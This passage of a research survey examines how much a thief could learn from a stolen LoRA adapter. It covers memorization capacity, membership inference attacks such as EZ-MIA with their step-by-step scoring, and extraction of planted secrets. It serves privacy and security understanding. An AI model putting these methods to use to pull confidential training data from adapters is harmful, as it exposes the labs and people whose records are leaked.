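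Repeating a code in the training data improved storage. In the earlier version, the experimenters compared the probability the model gave each true code with the probabilities it gave 10,000 decoys. The maximum score, 13.3 bits, meant the true code ranked first. Eight-digit codes that appeared 16 times averaged 12.0 bits after 300 training steps and reached the maximum after 800. Even codes that appeared once came within a few bits of the maximum.

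Reinforcement learning stored none of the codes, not even the two-digit ones. The experimenters used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it began with the correct code and 0 otherwise. The model saw each prompt three times and gave eight answers each time, for 24 attempts per prompt.

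Each guess at an eight-digit code has about a one in 100 million chance of being right. When all eight answers earn nothing, none scores better than the others, so training doesn't favour the true code. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains directly on the correct digits, which makes them more likely.

This explains the result less fully for two-digit codes. A model that guessed uniformly would have about a one-in-five chance of finding such a code in 24 attempts. But GRPO pushes the adapter towards the right digits only when a guess is correct, while supervised fine-tuning does so on every pass. Tan and colleagues also ran GRPO at a tenth of the learning rate they used for supervised fine-tuning, with a penalty that kept the model close to its base. Longer or more aggressive reinforcement learning might store some short codes.

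Thinking Machines offers a more general reason to expect reinforcement learning to store less. Every token of a supervised example can teach the model something, while a reward for a whole answer supplies about one bit, however long the answer is. The company trained on roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, so at one bit per answer the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. Its rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model had 3 million weights, more than enough to hold that information, and adapters this small learned as well as full fine-tuning.

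For the ten-project lab, it matters where the secret appears during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent might have a confidential method in its prompt and be rewarded for applying it. Training would then make the method more likely to appear in the agent's answers, and the adapter could retain it. The planted-code experiment does not cover this case, because its secrets never appeared in prompts. A lab might also run supervised fine-tuning on project documents before reinforcement learning, and the later training would not necessarily remove what the adapter had already stored.

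### How many facts can a small adapter learn?

Other experiments have used ordinary facts, which are less artificial than random codes. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) generated questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, and picked ones that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always got wrong. They trained rank-1 adapters, each with fewer than 2 million weights, on the model's MLPs. Some training sets also included either paraphrases of each question or facts the model already knew. The table gives the share of new facts for which the adapted model's response contained the right answer.

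| New facts | No additions | Ten paraphrases per fact | Ten known facts per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 99% | 48% |

Even 3,000 facts probably used only a small part of the adapter's capacity. If each answer were a choice among 50,000 names, recording it would take about 16 bits, and all 3,000 would take less than 50,000 bits. At two bits per weight, the adapter could hold over 3 million bits. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the missing facts to too little training.

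Training on new facts damaged some of the model's existing knowledge. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the test questions, while the adapted models almost never did. After training on just ten new facts, one model gave the answer "Alençon" 9,393 times, whereas the original model's most common answer appeared 661 times. A model trained on 500 new facts and 500 known ones made errors on questions it had previously always got right, and nearly a quarter of those errors were answers from the new facts. A stolen adapter might therefore reveal some of its training data in reply to unrelated questions. But the thief would also get confident wrong answers, and might struggle to tell which ones reflected the secret.

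An adapter can hold only a limited amount of information. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adapters for two 8-billion-weight models were trained to learn lists of fictional names and phone numbers. At a fixed rank, accuracy fell as the list grew, and lower-rank adapters reached their limit on shorter lists. When Back and colleagues split a 64,000-token phone book among several small adapters and always loaded the right one, accuracy stayed high. A single adapter with the same total number of weights could not learn the whole list.

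Back and colleagues also found that low-rank adapters stored the most knowledge per weight. Tan and colleagues do not find this consistently. In the earlier version of their paper, adapters on one small base model stored 1.7 bits per weight at rank 1 and 2.75 at rank 16, while adapters on a larger base model stored slightly less per weight at the higher rank. The two groups also use different measures. Back and colleagues divide the largest amount of data an adapter can learn above a set accuracy by its number of weights. Their main tests used at most 20,000 tokens of data and ranks as high as 1,024, so the largest adapters may have had unused capacity.

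### When can the model repeat what it has stored?

Stored bits are not the same as text a thief can read off. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied the difference by training adapters to reproduce texts exactly. They used two 8-billion-weight models and varied the adapter's rank r and the text's length ℓ. Except where the adapter had already learned the text well, the results closely fitted the formula

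ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

ΔL is how far training reduced the average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token. C, α, β and b are constants fitted to each model and type of data. C, α and β are positive, so a higher rank improves memorization and a longer text makes it harder. The formula held for real text, random tokens and mixtures of the two.

A low average loss did not guarantee that the model could recite the text. Suppose it gives 999 tokens of a 1,000-token text a probability of almost 1, but gives the remaining token a probability of 0.1. The average loss is close to zero, and the adapter lacks only about 3 bits of the text. But if the model always outputs its most likely next token (greedy decoding), it will probably get that token wrong. It then predicts every later token from a text that contains the error, which can cause more errors.

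Xu and colleagues repeatedly found that a few positions in the text stayed difficult even at higher adapter ranks. One position accounted for 28% of first errors in their random-token tests. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so it is certain to be right when the correct token's probability is above one half. It can also be right at a lower probability if every alternative is less likely.

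They then changed the training to concentrate on tokens with a probability below one half. They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to memorize a phone book, and averaged the results over lists of different lengths. At rank 16, the share of numbers the model recited perfectly rose from 38% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning to 71%. At rank 64, it rose from 59% to 100%. At each rank the adapters were the same size, so ordinary training had left some of their capacity for exact recall unused.

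If an adapter fails to recite a document, that is therefore only weak evidence that it does not contain the document. Someone with the adapter and its base model can see the probability of each token and try alternatives where the model is unsure. A thief also doesn't need the exact wording of every secret. A password is useless with one wrong character, but a thief can understand a training technique from a loose paraphrase.

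### Secrets that fit in a few lines

An adapter's limited capacity gives a lab little protection if the lab's most valuable secrets are short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a glimpse of a screen can reveal some algorithmic insights. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of AI companies' algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*.

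Ten lines of code with 40 characters each take 400 bytes, or 3,200 bits, uncompressed. At two bits per weight, an adapter could store them in 1,600 of its 40 million weights. In the earlier version of Tan and colleagues' study, a rank-1 adapter with only 12,288 weights memorized 21,000 bits of random data, enough for six such snippets. So a lab can't expect to choose an adapter large enough to be useful but too small to hold the secret.

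The way a lab prepares its data may also make the secret easier to learn. Of these experiments, the closest to the ten-project lab is by Back and colleagues, who trained adapters on individual machine-learning papers, using 15 recent ones. A language model graded the answers to 450 questions about the papers' facts, context and reasoning. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the original text gave an average score of 3.2. Training on questions and answers generated from the same text raised it to 5.9, and adding summaries, rewrites and the original text raised it to 6.8. A lab that wanted a capable project assistant would have good reason to prepare its documents this way, which would repeat each important idea many times in different words.

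Important ideas would recur even without this preparation. A password might appear only once in a project's files, but a successful training technique would probably appear in its code, experiment logs, plans and discussions. The results with planted codes suggest that supervised fine-tuning stores repeated information especially well.

A lab could miss this if it measured only the bits specific to individual training records. In the arithmetic test, Tan and colleagues subtracted whatever also helped the model with unseen problems, to separate memory from skill. If the lab ran a similar test on held-out project documents, knowing the secret technique would help the model predict those too. The lab would then subtract the technique as general skill, and the adapter could get a low memorization score while containing the secret the lab most wanted to protect.

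## Can a thief tell whether a particular document was used in training?

A thief who has both an adapter and its base model can often tell better than chance whether a document he holds was used in training, but he will miss most of the documents that were. In recent tests on LoRA adapters, a strong attack found between 1.5% and 47% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. A flag can therefore be good evidence that a document was used in training, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

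Membership inference can make a document more valuable to the thief who holds it. Suppose a rival lab receives a leaked memo that describes project 7's training recipe. The memo could be a forgery, or bait from the first lab's security staff. If the rival also gets project 7's adapter and finds signs that it was trained on the memo, the rival can spend money on the recipe with more confidence.

Researchers measure the success of these attacks in two ways. The AUC is the chance that an attack gives a random training record (a member) a higher score than a random unseen record, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of members the attack finds while wrongly flagging no more than a set share of non-members, such as 1%. The second measure matters more to a thief who has to act on a single result.

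### Comparing the adapted model with its base

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a document's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the documents it uses, so the attacker calculates the loss on the document in question and classifies it as training data if the loss is below a threshold.

This goes wrong because some text is easy for any model. Suppose the adapted model has a loss of 1.0 on a standard software licence and 2.5 on a strange experiment log. The threshold attack would pick the licence. If the base model has a loss of 1.1 on the licence and 4.0 on the log, though, the adapter has barely changed the first figure and has greatly lowered the second. The attacker can correct for difficulty by using the difference as his score:

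score(x) = L_base(x) − L_adapted(x)

Here L is the average loss on document x. The licence scores 0.1 and the log scores 1.5, so the log is now more likely to have been used in training.

Anyone who can run an adapter can make this comparison, because running it requires the base model it was trained on. They run the document through the base model once with the adapter attached and once without it. Ran, He and colleagues (2025) note in *LoRA-Leak* that a published adapter normally names its base model, so an outsider can download the right one. If the base model is private and a thief has only the adapter file, the thief cannot calculate either loss.

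### The early view that LoRA was safe

An adapter may reveal whether a particular document was used in training, even though it trains few weights. Wen and colleagues reported in 2023 that LoRA fine-tuning was not vulnerable to membership inference. According to Ran and colleagues, that result rested on one attack, and later work overlooked how much the public base model helps an attacker.

They therefore tried fifteen attacks on adapters for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. The training data came from news articles (AG News), chatbot conversations (OAsst) and medical exam questions (MedQA), with 8,000 to 10,000 records in each set. For each adapter, they tested how well the attacks could separate 512 records used in training from 512 unused records chosen at random from the same source. The table gives the AUC of two attacks on Llama-2-7B, with and without comparison to the base model.

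| Attack | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Loss, compared with base | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
| Least likely tokens | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Least likely tokens, compared with base | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

The better attack, Min-K%++, uses only the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, and adjusts each probability for how the model spread the rest over the alternatives. Comparing with the base model improved both attacks on all three datasets.

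Ran and colleagues trained conservatively, stopping after three passes over the data, when the models still did well on unseen text. After ten passes, the best AUC could approach 1.0, especially on Llama-2. A lab that wanted its agents to know a project in detail might well train for more than three passes.

The AUC also depended on which matrices the adapter modified. On the news data, an adapter on Llama-2's MLP matrices gave an AUC of 0.755, while one of similar size on the attention matrices gave 0.601. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that MLP adapters store more per weight.

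These results disprove the claim that LoRA prevents membership inference, but they don't show how useful the attacks would be. An AUC of 0.775 could come from an attack that identifies a few members with near certainty, or from one that gives only weak evidence about each member.

### Looking only at the model's mistakes

In January 2026, researchers at the software company JetBrains published a simple attack that does much better at low false-positive rates. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, call it EZ-MIA, where EZ stands for "error zone". It has four steps:

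1. Run the document through the adapted model and the base model, and record the log-probability that each gives to every actual token.
2. Keep only the positions where the adapted model's top guess is wrong.
3. At each of these positions, subtract the base model's log-probability from the adapted model's. Add up all the increases to get P, and the sizes of all the decreases to get N.
4. Calculate P/N, and call the document a member if the ratio is above a threshold.

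Suppose the adapted model gets five tokens of a short text wrong, and the changes at those tokens are +0.8, +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. The increases add up to P = 1.6 and the decreases to N = 0.4, so the ratio is 4. Doubling all five changes would leave the ratio at 4. This helps because fine-tuning moves the probabilities of some texts much more than others, whether or not they were in the training data.

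Tokens that the model predicts wrongly can still show that it trained on a document, because training pushes hardest on the tokens the model finds unlikely. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When the model trains on a text, each step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If p is 0.95, this factor is only 0.05. If p is 0.1, the factor is 0.9, and the token can become much more likely without becoming the model's first choice. A document outside the training data gets no such direct push, and its probabilities change only because it resembles documents that were in the data.

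Ilić and colleagues tested a Llama-2-7B adapter trained on AG News and found that members and non-members differed mostly at the positions where the model predicted the wrong token. At those positions, fine-tuning had moved the correct token up the model's ranking 56% of the time for members and 48% for non-members. At the positions the model got right, the figures were 15% and 13%.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B with its base on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 per token on members and 0.331 on non-members, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with membership. The largest gains were on words common in the subject as a whole, and were almost the same in both groups. The groups differed most clearly at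 tokens where the fine-tuned model did worse than its base, because its loss rose less on members. EZ-MIA's ratio can also reflect this difference, since smaller decreases in probability make N smaller.

Chen and colleagues designed an attack to keep a few very large changes from dominating the result. It slides a short window along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model predicts the text in the window better than the base model does, ignoring the size of the difference. Across eleven datasets, it identified an average of 14.6% of the training documents at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best older attack.

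EZ-MIA also needs little compute. It takes one run through each model and no training, whereas SPV-MIA, the leading attack before it, takes about 42 runs and a specially trained reference model. A thief could screen thousands of documents on a single machine.

### Does LoRA leak less than full fine-tuning?

Ilić and colleagues also compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on the same models and data. They trained each model on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens from XSum, a collection of news articles, and tested it on those passages and 10,000 unseen ones. The adapters had rank 16.

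| Base model | Members found, full fine-tuning | Members found, LoRA | AUC, full fine-tuning | AUC, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 0.993 | 0.553 |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 0.998 | 0.835 |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% | 0.999 | 0.840 |

The middle columns give the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, so the 1.5% for the smallest adapter is hardly better than guessing.

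LoRA leaked far less than full fine-tuning at every model size, but its advantage shrank as the models grew, from a factor of 55 on the smallest to 13 and then 6. Full fine-tuning already leaked close to the maximum on GPT-2-XL, so the gap could narrow on larger models only because the adapters leaked more. If the trend continued, an adapter on a frontier model might give little protection against this attack.

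Three points are too few to establish such a trend, and the AUC hardly changed between the two larger models. Other tests in the paper do not show a steady rise with size. On abstracts of medical papers, the attack found 46.4% of members for an adapter on an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, but only 6.5% for one on Qwen3-14B. On emails from the energy company Enron, it found about 3% for both models.

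The type of data seems to matter at least as much. With the same rank-16 setup, the attack identified 46.7% of the training examples for a Llama-2-7B adapter trained on AG News, but 9.4% for one trained on Wikipedia text. The AG News adapter leaked more than a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 trained on the same data (39.4%). For a Stable-Code-3B adapter trained on Python code, the attack identified 38.8%. This last result is probably the most relevant to the ten-project lab, because private codebases would be a large part of its training data.

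The comparison may also have been unfair. Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for both methods, but did not report whether the adapted and fully fine-tuned models predicted unseen text equally well. If the adapters learned less about the subject, some of their apparent privacy came from weaker training.

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by training Pythia-1B with each method to a similar loss on unseen text. They then tried two attacks. One compared the target with the base model. The other, RMIA, compared it with a shadow model, which the attacker trains the same way as the target but on different records from the same source. The table gives the AUC for training without added privacy protection.

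| Training data | LoRA, base for comparison | Full fine-tuning, base for comparison | LoRA, shadow model | Full fine-tuning, shadow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat dialogues | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GitHub code | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Enron emails | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LoRA leaked less when the attacker had only the base model for comparison, though the difference on emails was tiny. When the attacker used a shadow model, the attack separated members from non-members almost perfectly on three of these four datasets, even though the adapter had only about a million weights. LoRA's advantage may therefore depend largely on which model the attacker can use for comparison. The two attacks also calculate their scores differently, which may explain some of the second attack's better results.

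Most thieves would struggle to build such a good shadow model because they would need other records from the same project. An insider with some of the project's logs might manage it. A rival could try using logs from similar experiments, but when Ran and colleagues trained shadow models on news from a different source, those models were generally less useful than the base model.

A larger adapter also tends to leak more. *JUMP* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage gradually instead of writing from left to right. The AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.675 as the adapter's capacity increased, and was 0.938 for full fine-tuning. A lab that raised the rank to fit more of a project into its adapter would probably lose some of LoRA's protection.

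### Testing membership through queries alone

Someone with an account on the running system but none of its files usually cannot run the base model for comparison. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use extra text in the prompt instead.

One test relies on the idea that a model has little left to learn from a record it has already trained on. In one experiment, a 3-billion-weight Llama model was fine-tuned on medical conversations, then trained briefly on a mixture of records from the fine-tuning set (members) and records outside it (non-members). The extra training cut the loss by 0.368 on non-members and by 0.125 on members.

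An outsider can't train the model, but he can put a related example in the prompt and see whether it makes the known answer more likely. For a question x with answer y, and an example C placed before the question, the score is

score = log p(y | x) − log p(y | C, x)

A strongly negative score means the example helped a lot and the record is probably new to the model, while a score near zero means the example hardly helped and the record was probably used in training. The attacker tries several examples and keeps the lowest score. He can take the examples from public data or make them by blanking out random words of the answer he is testing.

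Most of the experiments used full fine-tuning, where the AUC reached 0.942 on the medical conversations. Against LoRA adapters, the version of the attack with public examples reached an AUC of 0.802 at rank 32 and 0.813 at rank 64. At a 1% false-positive rate, it found only 5.8% of members at rank 32 and 9.2% at rank 64, but those were still the highest rates of any attack in that comparison.

The method normally needs the probability of each token, which many commercial services do not reveal. Lu and colleagues adapted it to services that return only text by estimating the probabilities from how close in meaning the model's words were to the true ones. On a fully fine-tuned model, this version still had an AUC between 0.78 and 0.94 across three datasets. They did not report a text-only test on LoRA adapters. Hiding token probabilities therefore makes the attack harder, but a lab should not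 assume that it prevents the attack.

### When the secret was never a training target

EZ-MIA suits supervised fine-tuning, where the text the thief is testing was the training target. Many labs now also use on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own answers and a teacher model guides it token by token. The lab can give the teacher a reference answer that it withholds from the student. The ten-project lab, for example, might give the teacher a confidential recipe and train a project adapter to answer as the teacher would, without ever training it on the recipe's wording.

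In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, tested EZ-MIA on recent Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models of up to about 4 billion weights. On the fifteen fully fine-tuned models, it performed little better than chance, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.56. But the reference answers had still left a trace in the student models' outputs.

To test whether a record was used in training, the attacker trains eight reference models on similar data that excludes the records he is testing. He then has the target model write eight answers to the question. If the target gave a token a higher probability than all eight reference models did, he adds the full difference to the score. Otherwise, he subtracts only a small part of the shortfall. This attack had an average AUC of 0.875.

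The researchers also ran it against LoRA adapters on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training data | AUC, full fine-tuning | AUC, LoRA | Members found, full fine-tuning | Members found, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.916 | 0.646 | 41.8% | 9.8% |
| Medical questions | 0.967 | 0.787 | 74.0% | 26.8% |
| Code | 0.847 | 0.659 | 43.4% | 14.6% |

The last two columns again use a 1% false-positive rate. LoRA reduced the share of members found by a factor of roughly three or four, compared with 55 for GPT-2. It also improved the models' scores on the related tests less than full fine-tuning did, so some of the privacy may again have come from the models learning less.

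The attack is hard to carry out because the thief needs the question and the reference answer, the base model, the teacher, the training settings and some similar data. The similar data can be fairly loosely matched, since reference models still worked when trained on a different mathematics collection or on invented medical and mathematics records. The computing power needed to train the reference models is also falling. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026), which deals with models that handle both images and text, describes a way for an attacker with limited computing power to approximate a whole set of LoRA reference models.

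None of these tests used a frontier model. The largest adapted model was Qwen3-14B, so any estimate of how well the attacks would work on an adapter for a model with a trillion weights is an extrapolation.

### How much should the thief trust a flag?

When a test flags a document as training data, the flag's reliability depends on what share of the candidate documents were used in training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, therefore argues that claims about single documents require a low false-positive rate and a stated value for that share.

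EZ-MIA identified 17.6% of the training documents at a 1% false-positive rate when tested on the Llama-2-7B adapter trained on XSum. If a thief tests 1,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, he flags on average 17.6 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so about two thirds of his flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 were in the training data, he flags on average 1.8 of those 10 and 9.9 of the others, so about 15% of his flags are right.

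The thief can reduce false positives by raising the threshold. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 4.3% of the members of the same training set.

| Members among 1,000 candidates | False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 17.6 | 9.0 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 4.3 | 0.9 | 83% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
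| 10 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 30% |

A thief with many random documents will therefore get mostly false alarms, but one with a single plausible memo is in a much better position. If he thinks there is an even chance that the memo was in the training data, a flag at the 1% threshold raises that to about 95%. If he starts at 10%, a flag raises it to 66%. If the memo isn't flagged, an even chance falls only to about 45%, because the attack misses most training documents.

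These calculations assume that the thief knows the false-positive rate. Researchers can measure it because they have unseen records from the same source as the training data. A thief has to find or write documents that resemble the project's own and that he knows were not used in training. If he sets his threshold on ordinary news articles, a forged memo full of the project's vocabulary could easily pass it. He also needs short texts for comparison when he tests a short memo, because in one test by Ilić and colleagues, the documents that the attack wrongly flagged as training data averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all documents not used in training.

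*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a similar mistake with pretraining data. Some attacks appeared to work because the members and non-members came from different periods, so a classifier could tell them apart without querying the model. The LoRA results above are less open to this objection because both groups came from the same source.

Even a correct result does not fully settle whether a memo is authentic. The attack might flag a forgery that contains several paragraphs copied from real project documents. A real memo might go unflagged because it was never in the training data, or because the lab trained on summaries and questions made from it, which would probably weaken the signal from the original wording.

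### Testing a whole collection

A thief can more easily tell whether the lab trained on a particular collection, such as a suspected partner's dataset, than on a single document. *Excess Separability* describes work by Maini and colleagues showing that weak signals from many documents can add up to clear evidence about the set, even when they reveal almost nothing about any one document.

Suppose he has 1,000 documents from the suspected partner and uses the same attack at a 1% false-positive rate. He should expect about 10 flags if none of the documents were in the training data, and about 176 if all of them were. He could easily tell these cases apart. He would also have a good chance of detecting training on only a fifth of the collection, which would give about 43 flags. He still needs a comparable collection that the lab did not use, to check whether the flags reflect membership or just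 a shared subject.

A thief who wants to know which method a project uses may only need documents on the same subject as the training data. Suppose he tests published papers on five rival training methods, and the adapter lowers the loss much more on papers about the third than on the rest. The lab may never have trained on any of those papers. Its own notes on the third method could have made the subject familiar to the model, as common subject words did for the non-members in the tests by Chen and colleagues. A membership test would try to remove the effect of that familiarity, but this thief can use it as a clue to the lab's method. No experiment on a real research project has shown how reliable such a clue would be.

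## Can a thief recover the training text itself?

A thief who has an adapter and its base model can sometimes recover training text, but how much he gets depends on what he already knows. When experimenters let LoRA-tuned models write freely, almost nothing in the output matched the training data. When others prompted an adapted model with a person's name, it gave nearly all of that person's ten-digit ID number. A model can also leak a research secret by paraphrasing it, because a thief can use a technique without seeing its original wording.

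### Candidates and filters

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) describes extraction as a two-stage attack. The attacker first queries the model to generate text that may come from the training data, then uses membership inference to judge which of these candidates do.

Suppose a thief asks project 7's adapter for the batch size in the secret recipe and gets three different numbers over 20 tries. If the adapted model gives one of them a much higher probability than the base model does, that number is the best candidate. He can also train a small model with each number and see which works best, though he could not check an ID number this way.

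In an untargeted attack, the thief gives the model an empty or nearly empty prompt and collects whatever it writes as candidate training text. In a targeted attack, he asks a question whose answer is the secret, or begins a sentence that the secret would complete.

An untargeted attack requires no knowledge of the project, but it is a slow way to find a particular record. If an adapter has perfectly memorized 10,000 records and outputs one at random each time, a thief who takes 1,000 samples has less than a 10% chance of seeing the record he wants, whereas he might get it on the first try if he asks the right question.

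### Letting the model write freely

The best-known evidence that LoRA resists extraction comes from an untargeted attack. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights on scientific papers published after GPT-2's release. They prompted each model with only the start-of-text token and sampled 1,000 passages. They then used plagiarism-detection software to search the training papers for passages the models had copied, paraphrased or condensed.

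Wang and Li also varied how often each record appeared in the training data. With 20 copies of each record and ten passes through the data, the model trained on every record 200 times, and more than half of the passages from a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 counted as paraphrase plagiarism. For LoRA, the plagiarism rate stayed near zero at every model size and level of repetition.

A second test used a looser standard. Software turned each passage and each training document into a numerical vector, and a similarity of 0.8 or more between two vectors counted as a close match. Most passages from the LoRA models scored about 0.4 to 0.5. Wang and Li also trained adapters for two Llama 3 models on conversations between patients and doctors. Fewer than five passages from the larger model, which has 8 billion weights, reached 0.8.

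The study's design made a low result for LoRA more likely. The GPT-2 adapters modified only the attention layers, although adapters on the MLP layers store more per weight. Wang and Li also trained every method at the same learning rate, but LoRA often needs a higher one. Segal and colleagues, for example, used a rate ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning.

The similarity score is also a weak measure of memorization. In the tests on the smaller Llama model, text from the adapted models had a lower median similarity to the training data than text from the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on that data. The score must therefore depend largely on subject and style. It also compares whole passages, so a passage that gave away one crucial setting could score low if the rest of it was about something else.

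The experiment is good evidence that a thief can't collect a project's documents just by letting a small adapted model write at random. It provides little evidence about a thief who knows what project 7 works on and asks the model about it. Wang and Li say it is unclear whether more advanced attacks would extract more.

### Asking for a particular kind of secret

Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, tried a simple targeted attack. They planted 200 passwords in customer-support messages, each after the words "My credential is", and trained a LoRA adapter for OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. When they prompted the adapted model with the same words, they recovered 37 of the passwords.

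Marinelli and Eckhoff had deliberately made the passwords easy to memorize by training for 200 passes with a strong scaling factor. The passwords were also the first 200 on RockYou, a widely used list of common passwords, and one of them was "1234567890". A model that had never seen the messages might guess some of these, and they did not report how many the original model produced. They generally recovered the simpler passwords, which fits either memorization or guessing. So the 37 recoveries are weak evidence about how well a thief could extract a random key.

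Segal and colleagues avoided this problem by using secrets that no model could guess. They invented names, paired each with a random ten-digit ID number, and trained rank-64 adapters for Llama-2-7B on 3,000 pairs for 20 passes. Given a name, the model generated the number one digit at a time. The attacker recovered an average of 9.79 of the ten digits, while random guessing would get about 0.1 digits before the first mistake.

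Segal and colleagues' result depended on how they arranged the training data. When they joined many records into long training sequences, the adapters memorized too little to be useful for testing defences, so the researchers trained on each record separately. Two labs with the same documents and adapter size could have very different leaks if their software packed the text differently.

Xu and colleagues found that the base model also affects how much an adapter can reproduce. With ordinary training, their Qwen3-8B adapters reproduced 2% of the numbers in a phone book perfectly at rank 1, 85% at rank 16 and 100% at rank 64. Their Llama adapters reproduced far fewer at ranks 16 and 64. In all these tests, the experimenters supplied the name for each number. A thief without the names would first have to guess them or get them from the model.

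### Continuing a real document

A thief may already have part of a document, such as the first page of a leaked memo. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, tested whether a model would supply the rest. They mixed real medical records into a set of medical questions and answers, and included 30% of the records ten times each. After training the model, they gave it between 10 and 500 tokens of a record and compared the next 50 tokens it wrote with the original.

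The paper mainly studies federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model by exchanging weight updates instead of their data. In that setting, LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning. It also reduced memorisation in ordinary centralised training, which the ten-project lab would use.

The table shows the centralised results for adapters of different ranks on Llama 3.2 3B. A near match means a score above 0.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences two texts share.

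| Rank | Exact match, record included once | Exact match, included ten times | Near match, included once | Near match, included ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 2.6% | 37.9% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 3.5% | 58.1% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 4.1% | 62.3% |

A low rank gave good protection in this experiment, but rank alone did not determine how much leaked. Bossy and colleagues changed the scaling factor and the learning rate along with the rank. In their other experiments on the same model, adapters with their usual rank of 16 and no added protection produced near matches for 29% to 42% of the repeated passages. That is about as high as the rank-64 figure in the table.

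The adapters did about as well on medical exams at rank 4 as at rank 64, so a hospital could choose the lower rank and lose little exam performance. But a lab using a compartment adapter wants its agents to know what the records contain, so lowering the rank until the adapter can't recall them could defeat its purpose.

The closest 2026 tests on technical papers and code used full fine-tuning. Segal and colleagues trained models for 50 passes on paper abstracts and on Python solutions to programming problems. Given the beginning of a training example, the attacker predicted the next token correctly 84% of the time for both kinds of text, compared with 38% for unseen abstracts and 51% for unseen code.

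At that accuracy, a thief copying out a long program would make a mistake about every six tokens. He would have to find and correct each mistake before it caused errors in the rest of the text, though he could at least check whether the program runs. He could probably recover less from an adapter, judging by Bossy and colleagues' comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning.

### Why an earlier study ranked the methods differently

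Before most of this work on LoRA, *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of fine-tuning GPT-2. One trained only the model's head, the last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. Another used an older kind of adapter that inserts small extra layers into the model, in a large version with 7.1 million weights and a small one with 0.9 million.

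They measured leakage in two ways. First, they ran a membership test that compared the fine-tuned model with its base and allowed 10% false positives. Second, they planted 50 copies of the sentence "the secret number is 940955" and found where the number ranked among all possible six-digit numbers. The table gives results for models trained on Wikipedia text, with the paper's logarithmic scores converted into the approximate number of guesses a thief would need.

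| Measure | Full fine-tuning | Head only | Large adapter | Small adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records found | 19.2% | 81.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Guesses needed to reach the planted number | 370,000 | 570 | 42 | 560,000 |

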